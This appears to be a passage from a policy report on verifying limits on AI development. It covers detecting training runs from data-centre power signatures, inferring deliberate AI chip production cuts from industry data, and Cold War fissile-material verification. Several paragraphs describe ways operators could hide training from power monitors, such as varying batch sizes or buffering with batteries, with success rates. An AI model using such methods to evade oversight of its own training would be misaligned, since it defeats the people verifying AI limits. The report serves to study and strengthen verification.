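A government might agree to limit training but leave companies free to serve users. An observer would then need to know what the chips were being used for as well as how heavily they were used. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that it would be difficult to classify the work from power use if a state was trying to disguise it. Temporary access to the code would make this easier, because inspectors could record known examples of each kind of work.

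Three studies from 2026 have since tested the idea. Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chip's own sensors, which are easy to collect but pass through software that the operator controls and could use to falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They took five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated metering the power supply of a whole data centre.

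| Study | Access needed | Main result | Against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the chip, about once a second | 98.2% accuracy on average | 42.6% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the cables of each monitored chip | 97% accuracy | Detected 48–88% of training, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Fast, tamper-evident meter on the site's supply | Detected at least 96% of training runs, with 1% false alarms | Detected as few as 27% of five-minute samples, but 87% of runs within a day |

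The method that Kimpson and colleagues tested relies on a regular cycle in the power used for training. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then exchange results, and repeat this roughly once a second. Their power use drops by about 30 per cent during each exchange. Chips serving users handle requests that arrive at different times, so their combined power use fluctuates without a regular cycle.

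The beat of a real training run drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest one. The detector therefore splits the recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and searches for the strongest path that changes frequency only gradually. It raises the alarm if that path stands out enough from the background. With 288 five-minute samples a day, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about three false alarms daily at an innocent site. The researchers therefore also combined the samples into a single test of the whole run, which has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent.

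They then tried eight ways of hiding the beat. The only one that worked well was to vary greatly how much data the chips process before each exchange of results. This doesn't slow processing, but the model learns less from the same amount of computing. In a small experiment, the most effective version needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. It is unknown whether a frontier model would need as large an increase. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

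A battery between the chips and the meter might be a better disguise. It could discharge during each calculating phase and recharge during each exchange, so that the meter recorded a flat load. Operators have legitimate reasons to install such batteries, which also protect the grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a second meter behind the battery, but that takes the observer further into the site. Innocent work can also cause false alarms. For example, processing a large batch of documents overnight may produce a power pattern much like that of training.

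Outsiders can't do any of this with the power data they can get today. The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second it found only a third of the training runs, and at one every two seconds it did no better than chance. A grid operator's five-minute average combines about 300 beats and also includes every other customer in the region.

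Less frequent measurements from a single site might give a weaker clue. In a simulated data centre serving users, Vercellino and colleagues found that power rose after 9 in the morning and fell after 10 at night, so a site with a flat load might be training. But the daily pattern faded when the servers were nearly full, and a company with users on several continents could fill the quiet hours. Power levels don't clearly distinguish the two uses either, since maximum power was 73 per cent of the rated load at the simulated training site and 80 per cent at the one serving users.

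Sensors on the public grid are the only outside source fast enough to record the rapid swings in power demand that training produces. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that the demand of 100,000 H100s training in sync could swing by about 67 MW, with most of the variation between 0.2 and 3 times a second. A swing that large might disturb the voltage enough for a sensor outside the site to detect it. None of these studies tested this, however, and the sensor would have to distinguish one site's swings from those of its neighbours.

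For now, an outside observer cannot check a limit that applies only to training. A fast meter on the supply cable might make this possible, but the observer would need permission from the operator, the utility or the government to install it and keep it secure. Even then, the meter would suit a ban better than a cap, because the beat shows that training is happening but not how large the run is. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that working out the size requires a separate measurement of energy, which gives only a loose bound on the amount of calculation if the operator is trying to deceive.

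### Electricity use and gas emissions of chip factories

The chipmaker TSMC used roughly 25 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, between 8 and 9 per cent of Taiwan's consumption. The company publishes its electricity use once a year. Taiwan's energy statistics come out monthly, but they cover the whole electronics industry, including makers of memory, screens and circuit boards.

TSMC's electricity use follows its output only weakly. In 2023 it shipped about 12 million wafers, down from 15.3 million the year before, yet its electricity use rose. New factories were starting up, and the newest chips need more manufacturing steps and machines that use more power. A factory also has to filter its air and keep its temperature and humidity steady day and night, however many wafers it processes.

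If 60 per cent of a factory's power use is fixed in this way, halving its output would lower its consumption by only 20 per cent. A cut confined to AI chips would be far harder to see. If the four big American designers halved their orders, advanced output would fall by 5 per cent and TSMC's power use by 2 per cent at most. That is less than 0.2 per cent of Taiwan's electricity use, and a mild summer would make a bigger difference. Meter readings from a single factory could reveal a shutdown, but probably not a switch from AI chips to phone processors.

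Chipmakers also release small amounts of fluorinated gases, which they use to etch wafers and clean their machines. Atmospheric scientists can measure these gases at very low concentrations, and a station on the South Korean island of Jeju samples air arriving from much of East Asia. Researchers combine such measurements with wind models to estimate emissions for whole countries or regions, usually by year.

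Other industries also emit these gases. Makers of flat screens and solar cells use nitrogen trifluoride, and aluminium smelters emit carbon tetrafluoride. By contrast, krypton-85, which escapes when a plant extracts plutonium from spent nuclear fuel, has far fewer other large sources. Emissions also depend on how well each factory treats its exhaust. If equipment that destroys 95 per cent of the gas slips to 90 per cent, emissions double with no change in production. Measuring emissions also would not reveal a switch to phone processors, because they go through similar etching and cleaning steps.

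## Could outsiders tell that chip production had been deliberately cut?

Outsiders would find it hard to measure or explain the shortfall from an unannounced production cut when chip output can grow by a fifth in one quarter. A company could hold back a lot of production and still report growth, and a fall in output might have causes other than a deliberate cut.

### The smallest drop that would stand out

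Two sets of estimates of TSMC's 3 nm wafer output in 2025 give a rough idea of how large a cut would have to be. Epoch AI calculates its series from TSMC's revenue and an assumed price, and SemiAnalysis publishes the other. They imply these growth rates:

| Change between quarters of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to second | 24% | 33% | 9 points |
| Second to third | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
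| Third to fourth | 20% | 28% | 8 points |

Epoch AI's three growth rates average 18 per cent, so suppose an observer expects 18 per cent growth in the next quarter. The estimate for that quarter could differ from 18 per cent without any deliberate cut, for several reasons:

- Growth varies from quarter to quarter. The standard deviation of Epoch AI's three rates is 7.2 points.
- Three quarters are too few to establish the true average, which adds an uncertainty of 7.2 ÷ √3 = 4.2 points.
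- The estimates contain errors. The typical gap between the two series, 7.3 points, is a rough guide to their size.

If these errors are independent, they combine to √(7.2² + 4.2² + 7.3²), or about 11 points. An observer who accepts a false alarm in one quarter out of twenty should raise the alarm when growth falls short of expectations by 1.645 times that amount, about 18 points. Expected growth is also 18 per cent, so the observer would raise the alarm when output stops growing. Output would then be 100 instead of the expected 118, a shortfall of 15 per cent.

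The observer would still miss a cut of exactly that size half the time. A cut would have to be about twice as large, or 31 per cent of expected output, to be detected 95 per cent of the time.

These figures are only illustrative, because they come from three quarterly changes. The two series probably share some sources, so both could be wrong in the same direction, in which case the gap between them would understate the error. But the calculation counts some noise twice, because errors in Epoch AI's estimates also make its growth rates more variable.

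The choice of quarters matters even more. Epoch AI's series fell by 19 per cent, from 300,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2024 to 244,000 in the first quarter of 2025. Phone makers' seasonal orders may explain the fall, but the 15 per cent rule would still have triggered an alarm. Including that quarter in the calculation raises the threshold to about a third of expected output.

### From wafers to AI chips

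The 15 per cent refers to all 3 nm wafers, most of which go into phones and other products. If AI chips use a share *s* of the wafers, cutting AI chip production by *x* per cent lowers total output by only *s* × *x* per cent. The smallest detectable cut in AI chip production is therefore about 15% ÷ *s*.

| AI chips' share of output | Smallest AI cut that would show |
|---|---|
| 10% | None, since even a complete halt would be too small |
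| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 87% | 17% |

The four big American designers took about 10 per cent of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025, so outsiders could not have detected even a complete halt in their production from wafer totals. They took 87 per cent of TSMC's packaging capacity, so packaging looks like a much better indicator. But the 17 per cent threshold for detecting a cut depends on outsiders measuring packaging output as accurately as wafer output, and TSMC doesn't publish its packaging output.

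Packaging estimates can also give false signals. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 99 per cent of TSMC's packaging capacity in the first quarter of 2025 and 83 per cent in the second. An observer might have mistaken the unused capacity for a cut in AI chip production, but TSMC had expanded capacity faster than the designers filled it.

If growth stays low for a year, the observer can average four quarters, which lowers the threshold from 18 points to about 11. But if growth is 11 points too low in each of those quarters, output will be about a third below its expected level by the time the observer can confirm the cut. Waiting helps less if production drops once and then grows at its usual rate.

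Averaging two equally accurate indicators with independent errors would also lower the threshold, but only from 18 points to about 16. Even a perfect count would lower it only to 14, because growth itself varies between quarters.

Purchase commitments could be a more useful indicator because they can change before production does. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). A company that planned to make fewer chips would probably stop making new commitments well before its sales fell. If it cut production suddenly, it might have to pay for components it no longer wanted, and that cost would appear in its accounts.

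A cut in AI chip production is harder to detect from TSMC's total output if TSMC sells the freed wafers to other customers. If AI chips use a share *s* of all wafers and TSMC resells a fraction *r* of those freed by the cut, the smallest visible AI cut rises to 15% ÷ (*s* × (1 − *r*)). When *s* and *r* are both one half, the AI cut would have to reach 60% to be visible. If TSMC resold all the freed wafers, total output would stay the same however large the cut.

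### Why the stock can keep growing

A cut large enough to be obvious might still leave the world with far more computing capacity than before. Suppose the stock of AI chips has a capacity of 100 at the start of a year and factories are about to add 130, which is close to the pace of 2026. The stock would reach 230 by the end of the year, or 165 if governments halved the additions. A 90 per cent cut would still let the stock grow by 13 per cent, unless owners scrapped old chips.

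An observer would find it hard to tell 165 from 230 by looking at data centres. Epoch AI estimates that its listed sites hold between 30 and 79 per cent of world capacity, so a central estimate of 230 is consistent with anything from about 134 to 353. The observer would be more likely to detect the cut from packaging or sales figures, but would then have to explain to a worried government why capacity had grown by 65 per cent despite the cut.

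### How likely is a deliberate cut, given a fall?

Once an observer is sure that production has fallen, Bayes' rule gives the probability that somebody cut it on purpose. The rule combines how common deliberate cuts are with how often a fall appears with and without one. Suppose that:

- 5 per cent of periods include a deliberate cut
- the observer sees a fall in 90 per cent of those periods
- the observer also sees a fall in 20 per cent of ordinary periods

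Out of 1,000 periods, 50 include a deliberate cut, and 45 of those show a fall. Of the other 950, 190 show a fall for ordinary reasons. The probability that a fall reflects a deliberate cut is therefore 45 ÷ (45 + 190), or 19 per cent. That is almost four times the 5 per cent probability before the fall was seen, but an ordinary cause is still about four times as likely as a deliberate cut.

All three inputs are assumptions, although 20 per cent is plausible for ordinary falls, since one of the seven quarterly changes in Epoch AI's 3 nm series for 2024 and 2025 was a fall. The answer depends heavily on the starting probability. It drops to 4 per cent if deliberate cuts occur in 1 per cent of periods, and rises to 53 per cent if they occur in 20 per cent.

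A second production figure may add little, because a slump in demand would lower both figures. Prices and inventories are more informative. When demand falls, prices drop and unsold chips pile up, whereas a producer that cuts output while demand is strong should see prices rise and inventories shrink. If prices rise in 60 per cent of deliberate cuts but only 10 per cent of ordinary falls in production, rising prices would raise the probability of a deliberate cut from 19 to 59 per cent. The observer would still have to rule out a shortage of parts, which also raises prices.

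### The memory makers' cuts of 2022–23

Memory companies deliberately cut production in 2022 and 2023 to stop a collapse in prices. South Korea, home to the two largest, publishes monthly chip production figures, so these cuts are a good test of whether outsiders can tell from the effects of a cut that it was deliberate.

Micron announced in November 2022 that it was starting about 20 per cent fewer wafers than in its fourth fiscal quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *Micron Announces Further Actions to Address Market Conditions* (2022). It still expected its 2023 supply of NAND, the memory used for storage, to grow by a single-digit percentage, measured in bits. Newer manufacturing processes fit more bits on each wafer, so a company can start fewer wafers and still supply more memory.

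Samsung was less forthcoming. On 31 January 2023 it ruled out "forced" production cuts but said that moving production lines and adjusting equipment would inevitably slow growth in its memory output (KED Global, 2023). Asia Business Daily called the company's similar promise to avoid "artificial" cuts a play on words, since it left room for "natural" ones. Some outsiders therefore suspected a cut from Samsung's wording more than two months before the company announced one.

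Official figures then showed that South Korean chip output in February was 41.8 per cent lower than a year earlier and inventories were 33.5 per cent higher, according to Bloomberg's *South Korea Cuts Chip Production Most Since Global Financial Crisis* (2023). Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Production Down 17%... Largest Drop Since December 2008* reported the drop from January and attributed it to worsening exports. Bloomberg also treated the figures as a sign of weak demand.

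About a week later, on 7 April, Samsung announced a "meaningful" production cut. Lee and Yang (2023) wrote that neither Samsung officials nor analysts could recall a similar announcement before, and that memory prices had fallen by about 70 per cent in nine months. Bloomberg had been right about demand, which was also why Samsung cut production. Outsiders can't use prices and inventories to tell a deliberate cut from a slump when the slump prompted the cut.

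The next month's figures were even more confusing. Output in March rose by 35.1 per cent from February, the largest monthly increase in 14 years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Base Effect Boosts March Industrial Production* (2023). If both monthly changes are accurate, March output was about 12 per cent above January's. The quarterly figures were clearer. Output was 9.1 per cent lower than in the previous quarter and 33.8 per cent lower than a year earlier.

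An official at Statistics Korea said that the March jump was temporary and that the trend was downward, partly because Samsung had just announced a cut. An outside verifier would have to test that announcement against the data instead of using it to interpret them. This would have been difficult because Samsung never said how much it intended to cut, as Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to Cut 3D NAND and DRAM Production* (2023) pointed out.

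### Nvidia's H20 after April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors on 15 April, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Outsiders therefore learned of the problem and its cause at the same time, within six days.

Outsiders would have had trouble noticing the disruption to H20 sales from Nvidia's sales figures. The H20 had brought in about 13 per cent of Nvidia's compute revenue since early 2024, yet Nvidia (2025) reported that total revenue in the quarter to 27 April rose by 12 per cent from the previous quarter, to $44.1 billion. The company had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s and took a $4.5 billion charge for unwanted inventory and purchase commitments. The charge was visible, but without Nvidia's explanation an analyst might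 have attributed it to a forecasting mistake.

Nvidia forecast revenue of $45 billion for the next quarter, after subtracting about $8 billion for lost H20 sales. With those sales, the forecast would have been $53 billion and growth 20 per cent instead of 2. The shortfall of 18 points, or 15 per cent of the expected total, matches the threshold calculated above for wafers. The match is a coincidence, because revenue and wafer counts have different errors, but it gives a sense of scale. Nvidia could lose one of its main products and its revenue would only level off for a quarter.

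By August, Washington had relaxed its restriction, but Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from using the H20. Nvidia then told suppliers to stop work on the chip, according to a report by The Information cited in Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Asks Suppliers to Halt H20 Work, Information Says* (2025). Amkor packaged the chip and Samsung supplied its memory (TrendForce, *NVIDIA Reportedly Asks Samsung, Amkor, and Foxconn to Pause H20 Production*, 2025).

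Unnamed sources disclosed Nvidia's instructions the same week they were issued. Company accounts would have taken months to show any effect, and a fall in Amkor's packaging revenue would not have shown which customer had stopped ordering or that pressure from Beijing was the cause.

### The H200, on and off

The H200's history in 2026 is harder to follow. At the end of 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Chinese demand for the chip was strong and that Nvidia planned to supply 700,000 from stock and another 1.3 million later in 2026. Nvidia had reportedly asked TSMC to make more.

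Chinese customs then refused to let the chips in. Suppliers stopped making H200 components in January, according to a Reuters report relayed by Mediafax's *China a blocat cipurile Nvidia H200*. They had been working at full capacity to prepare for March deliveries. Chinese officials gave no public explanation and did not say whether the ban was permanent.

On 5 March Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the capacity at TSMC to its newer Vera Rubin hardware. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026) linked the halt to uncertainty over US export controls and to Beijing's efforts to support Chinese chipmakers.

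Less than two weeks later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had orders from many Chinese customers and was restarting production, according to *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). His mention of a restart made the earlier report of a halt more believable.

The chips that eventually reached China barely affected Nvidia's accounts. The first deliveries made up less than 1 per cent of its $89 billion in data centre revenue for the quarter to 26 July (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). In the following quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200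 shipments to China* (2026). Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China.

Nvidia's total data centre revenue that quarter was $107.6 billion, 21 per cent more than in the previous quarter. If it had sold no Hopper chips to China, revenue would still have grown by about 18 per cent. An outsider who saw only the total would have had no reason to suspect that those sales had stopped.

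The March halt is also a real example of how reusing freed capacity can hide a cut. If the Financial Times was right, TSMC's lines stayed busy making a newer chip. Rubin systems brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October, so anyone who had confirmed the H200 halt and concluded that Nvidia was slowing down would have been wrong.

### The pause at Fairwater

Satellite images show that work stopped in January 2025 on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin. Epoch AI infers that the phase will take longer than Microsoft planned. It does not say when or how the pause first became public, so the case is not evidence that satellites can reveal a pause before a company or local newspaper does.

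An observer with only the images might have thought Microsoft was redesigning the building, waiting for equipment, reconsidering demand or pausing work for the Wisconsin winter. Images taken over several months could rule out the weather, but they could not distinguish a change of business plan from a decision to slow AI development. Neither would have reduced the computing capacity already in use.

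### Would silent restraint reassure anyone?

Companies and their suppliers provided nearly all the explanations in these cases, openly or through leaks. A government that wanted to slow AI without saying so would have to keep them quiet, and outsiders would then have only the production figures.

A government might still have reasons to cut production without announcing it. Slower production at home might reduce the risk from the country's own AI systems even if no one else noticed. The government would also avoid a fight with investors and with politicians who see AI as a race, and would not alert rivals to a chance to catch up.

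But silent restraint would do little to reassure a rival. The rival would probably miss a small cut. If it noticed a large one, it would still think a slump or a supply problem was the likelier cause, given the 19 per cent in the example above. It might even take the fall as a sign of weakness and speed up. The government would also have made no promise to keep production down, so a cautious rival would have to plan for the government to restore it.

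A private message announcing a cut would make the government that received it much more confident that a fall in production was deliberate. Suppose one government tells another that it will cut AI chip packaging by 30 per cent over the next two quarters. The other government doesn't fully trust the message, but it now gives a deliberate cut a 30 per cent chance instead of 5. It also knows the size and timing of the fall to look for, and perhaps only 5 per cent of ordinary periods would produce a matching fall. If the fall then appears, and 90 per cent of real cuts would produce it, the probability of a deliberate cut is 89 per cent.

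The weakness of this approach is that a government could take credit for a slump it saw coming. In March 2026, for example, the US government could have presented the H200 halt as restraint while TSMC used the same capacity for faster chips. A cut is more convincing when demand is strong, because it costs more and ordinary falls are rarer. If only 5 per cent of ordinary periods show a fall, the probability in the original example rises from 19 to 49 per cent, even without a message.

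A more ambitious idea is for two countries to cut production in response to each other without a formal agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union announced parallel cuts in fissile material production in this way in 1964. Each government could act without a treaty or long negotiations over inspections, and could reverse its cut if the other did not respond. This makes going first less risky, although lost production would be hard to recover quickly.

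Mutual cuts in chip production can work only if each side can see what the other has done. Small trial cuts would be the easiest politically, but they are also the most likely to be missed because of noise in the data. Outsiders would be much more likely to notice a cut of 30 per cent or more in chip packaging that lasted several quarters, provided they could measure packaging well.

False alarms could also wreck the arrangement. Suppose each side checks the other every quarter and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the cut has ended. Over two years they would make 16 such judgements, with a 56 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of at least one false alarm. If each side reacted only after reaching that conclusion two quarters in a row, the chance would fall below 4 per cent, provided errors in successive quarters were independent. The delay would also give a real violator an extra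 three months before the other side reacted.

A Chinese cut would be harder to check than an American one, because outsiders have only rough estimates of Huawei's output. China could respond with a more visible step, such as halting construction at its largest data centres. It could also have Huawei publish how many chips it makes, as Cambricon already does, but the United States would have to decide whether to believe the figure.

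## How well have outsiders judged fissile material production without inspections?

During the Cold War, American intelligence found every Soviet site that made plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), and estimated the power supply of one of the largest to within about 10 per cent. Its estimates of how much material the sites produced were much less accurate, and its analysts missed a change of technology that made power supply a misleading guide to output.

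### What each process gives away

Reactors make plutonium when uranium-238, the common form of uranium, absorbs neutrons. As a rule of thumb, a reactor makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat, so an observer who knew its average power could estimate its output. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) gives the output of one of the later Soviet reactors as about 500 kg a year. At that rate, the reactor would have averaged about 1,400 MW of heat, which its operator had to release into a river, a lake or the air.

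Workers then dissolve the used fuel in acid and separate the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. Dissolving the fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that reacts with almost nothing and passes through ordinary filters. The amount of gas depends on how much energy the fuel produced, so observers can use it to roughly estimate the amount of plutonium. They can sample the air downwind of a plant, or estimate global releases and subtract what known plants released. The subtraction works badly if civilian plants release far more krypton than the military plant. An operator can also reduce releases by trapping the gas at very low temperatures or by storing the fuel before reprocessing, since half the krypton decays in about eleven years.

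Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is made by increasing the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and weapon-grade uranium about 90 per cent. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Podvig's totals imply about 210 SWU for each kilogram of weapon-grade uranium.

The early plants used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. This takes roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU. A modern centrifuge, which separates the gas by spinning it, needs about 50. To make 25 kg of HEU in a year, roughly enough for one warhead, a diffusion plant would draw a steady 1.5 MW. A centrifuge plant would draw about 30 kW, about what four H100 servers use in heavy training.

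### A power grid in a magazine photograph

In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once managed Boston's electricity flows, found a photograph of the Urals power grid's control room in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. A board on the control room wall showed the region's power stations, transmission lines and substations, but censors had taped over the names and meters. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how Reeves used the photograph to estimate the power supply of three nuclear sites.

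Reeves recognised a hydroelectric station near Perm from the arrangement of its power lines and worked outwards from there. He compared the board with more than a hundred references in Soviet newspapers and journals, reports from returning prisoners of war, and pictures taken by camera balloons. One book gave the length of a new line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance on a map and found the line ended at the enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk, well short of the city.

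By April 1959 Reeves had estimated that the enrichment plant drew 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 per cent, and the plutonium site at Kyshtym 150 MW, plus or minus 30 per cent. Three months later a U-2 spy plane photographed the enrichment plant, but cloud hid Kyshtym. The pictures showed that Reeves's figure for the enrichment plant was only about 10 per cent too high. He had also found that up to 100 MW went to an unidentified complex further north, which turned out to build and store nuclear weapons. He could tell from the power supply that the complex was large, but not what it was for.

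### From megawatts to kilograms

Lowenhaupt wrote that a plant's output is directly proportional to the power it consumes, but an analyst also has to know the plant's efficiency to calculate one from the other. If the CIA had taken the corrected figure of about 910 MW and assumed 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, a typical value for American plants, it would have estimated about 3.2 million SWU a year, enough for about 15 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium. Podvig's later reconstruction puts the site's capacity at 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957 and 1.8 million in 1962, enough for 4 to 9 tonnes. An almost perfect power estimate could therefore have led to an output estimate two to three and a half times too high.

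American analysts knew that their estimates of Soviet uranium enrichment were uncertain. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* cites a 1965 US intelligence estimate that had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into Soviet diffusion plants but very uncertain ones for the plants' efficiency and production capacity. Even a well-placed spy might not have been able to supply the missing information. At the Soviet Union's first plutonium complex, only the director knew the production plans, and a former chief engineer recalled that he himself had not known them.

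Hiding the sites themselves was much harder. The Soviet Union built them in closed cities that appeared on no public map, and put three plutonium reactors inside a mountain in Siberia. Bukharin nevertheless finds that the United States had identified all the production centres by 1965. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, had moved the first plutonium complex to a lake so that it would not need cooling towers, whose steam might reveal it. Decades later, a Landsat image showed warm water from its reactors spreading through the lake.

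### The switch to centrifuges

A US report noted in 1960 that centrifuge plants were "easier to conceal" than diffusion plants, according to Burr (2010), in *We can't go on the way we are*. By then the Soviet Union had been running a pilot centrifuge plant in a former diffusion building at Verkh-Neyvinsk for three years. In July 1964 an American intelligence estimate nevertheless judged significant centrifuge production unlikely, partly because the Soviet diffusion plants were so large. The first industrial centrifuges were already operating that year. Bukharin says the industrial plant was fully operational by 1964, while Podvig says it opened in three phases between 1964 and 1966.

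Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge project, went home and patented a centrifuge design. Soviet officials thought he had stolen it but did not complain, because doing so would have revealed their secret interest in centrifuges.

By 1979 centrifuges had replaced diffusion at Verkh-Neyvinsk, and Podvig puts the site's capacity at 9.5 million SWU a year, more than five times the 1962 figure. If the Soviet machines used 100 kilowatt-hours per SWU, twice as much as modern ones, the enrichment plant needed only about 110 MW, almost nine-tenths less than before. An observer who judged output by electricity use would have concluded that production had fallen. Upgrading the chips in a data centre creates a milder version of this problem, because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity.

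### The cutbacks of April 1964

On 20 April 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union announced that they would make less fissile material for weapons, and Britain joined them the next day. None of them agreed to inspections. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes President Johnson's promise to cut plutonium production by 20 per cent and enriched uranium production by 40 per cent, including cuts he had already ordered.

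The Soviet promise was vaguer. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev said his government would stop building two large plutonium reactors, but he gave no figure for uranium-235. He wanted to base the Soviet cut on the total production of the NATO countries, and he knew nothing about France's plans.

Alec Douglas-Home, the British prime minister, told Parliament that military plutonium production was "being gradually terminated" (Hansard, 1964). When asked how the arrangement would be policed, he replied that nobody had thought inspection necessary, because the arrangement suited everyone and so nobody would be tempted to break it.

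Johnson had suggested that closed plants might be open to inspection, but Khrushchev ignored the suggestion in his reply. The Soviet ambassador then remarked that traditional policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. American officials had reservations too. The State Department's *Notes of Meeting* describes a discussion of four reactors that the United States planned to close. One of them, at Savannah River, was essentially the same as four others that would stay in service, so inspecting it would have revealed how those worked.

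| Country | What it promised | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 per cent less plutonium and 40 per cent less enriched uranium | Closed the four reactors by mid-1965 and stopped making HEU for weapons in 1964 |
| Soviet Union | Two reactors left unbuilt and an unspecified cut in uranium-235 | Enrichment capacity rose from about 5 million SWU a year in 1963 to 13 million in 1971 |
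| Britain | A gradual end to military plutonium production | Production of plutonium for weapons ended in 1995 |

The British date comes from Mian and von Hippel's *Policy and Technical Issues Facing a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*. The Soviet capacities are sums of Podvig's estimates for four plants. These capacities don't prove that Khrushchev broke his promise, because capacity may stand idle and some of it later made fuel for power stations. Douglas-Home had also described the American and Soviet measures as reductions in *planned* production. A government can cut its plans while its output rises, and an outsider who has never seen the plans can't check whether they were cut.

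Khrushchev's promise about reactors was hardly easier to test. A new plutonium reactor started up at Seversk in Siberia in 1965, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Decommissioning plutonium reactors*. Khrushchev could still have kept the promise by leaving two other reactors unbuilt, so an American analyst would have needed to know which two he meant.

Soviet observers had an easier task. Johnson gave percentages for the American cuts, and the US government issued a press release with details on the day of his speech. The annual report of the Atomic Energy Commission (1965), which ran the American plants, also had a section on the effect of the cuts. If Khrushchev had promised a 40 per cent cut at a diffusion plant, American analysts could probably have confirmed the fall in its power supply, since their error was about 15 per cent. They would still have had to rule out a switch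 to centrifuges.

In 1968 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, were confident that the United States could detect any plants large enough to add significantly to the Soviet stockpile. But they warned that "the type and rate of production cannot be determined accurately", according to the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense Clifford*.

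The lack of proof seems to have done little harm at the time. The United States had greatly expanded its production in the 1950s and was well ahead, so it risked little by going first. China said the United States had deceived the Soviet Union.

### China's undeclared halt

China's halt to its production of fissile material for weapons is the closest historical parallel to an unannounced reduction in chip output. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had all declared an end to their production for weapons by the mid-1990s. China made no such declaration, but Mian and von Hippel say that it let others know informally, at around the same time, that it had suspended production. They date the end of its HEU production to between 1987 and 1989 and the end of its plutonium production to 1991. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts from sixteen countries,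 likewise says in its *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* that China had indicated the halt "unofficially".

Outsiders therefore learned of the halt partly from China, several years after it began. The state of China's plants was consistent with a halt, though the evidence was clearer for plutonium than for uranium. *Should And Can the FMCT Be Effectively Verified?* (Zhang, 2008) lists both of China's military reprocessing plants as shut down. Without reprocessing, China could not have extracted new plutonium for weapons.

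China's two diffusion plants switched to making low-enriched uranium for civilian use after they stopped producing HEU, and one was not decommissioned until 1999. Their roofs would have stayed warm and their substations in use, so a satellite could not have shown when HEU production ended. TSMC's reported switch from H200s to newer chips in 2026 was hard to see for the same reason.

The halt was also easy to reverse. Mian and von Hippel write that China was unwilling to renounce the option of restarting, apparently because it worried about American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons.

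New plants have since made the question harder to answer. In 2008 Zhang recorded one pilot reprocessing plant for civilian fuel, in Gansu province, and plans for a commercial one around 2020. China has since been building larger reprocessing plants in Gansu and two fast reactors at Xiapu on the south-east coast. Reactors of this type can make weapon-grade plutonium in a layer of uranium around the core. China describes the programme as civilian. In 1998 it agreed, along with the other four established nuclear powers, to declare its civilian plutonium stock every year, but it stopped publishing the figure after the one for 2016. Outsiders can watch the buildings and might detect krypton-85, but they could not tell from either whether the plutonium was for power stations or warheads.

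The number of Chinese warheads doesn't show whether China has restarted plutonium production either. Mian and von Hippel reproduce a 2013 estimate of 1.8 tonnes of military plutonium, enough for about 450 warheads at 4 kg each. By 2024 the US government put China's arsenal at more than 600. The difference might come from new production, but it could also come from an underestimate of the old stock, which later estimates put nearer 3 tonnes, enough for more than 700 warheads.

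### What commercial satellites could confirm

Zhang wrote his 2008 study in response to the Bush administration, which wanted a treaty to end production for weapons but opposed international inspections. It proposed that each country rely on its own intelligence, commercial satellite images and other open sources. Zhang asked what such images could show at each kind of plant:

| Plant | Features visible from above | What images could establish |
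|---|---|---|
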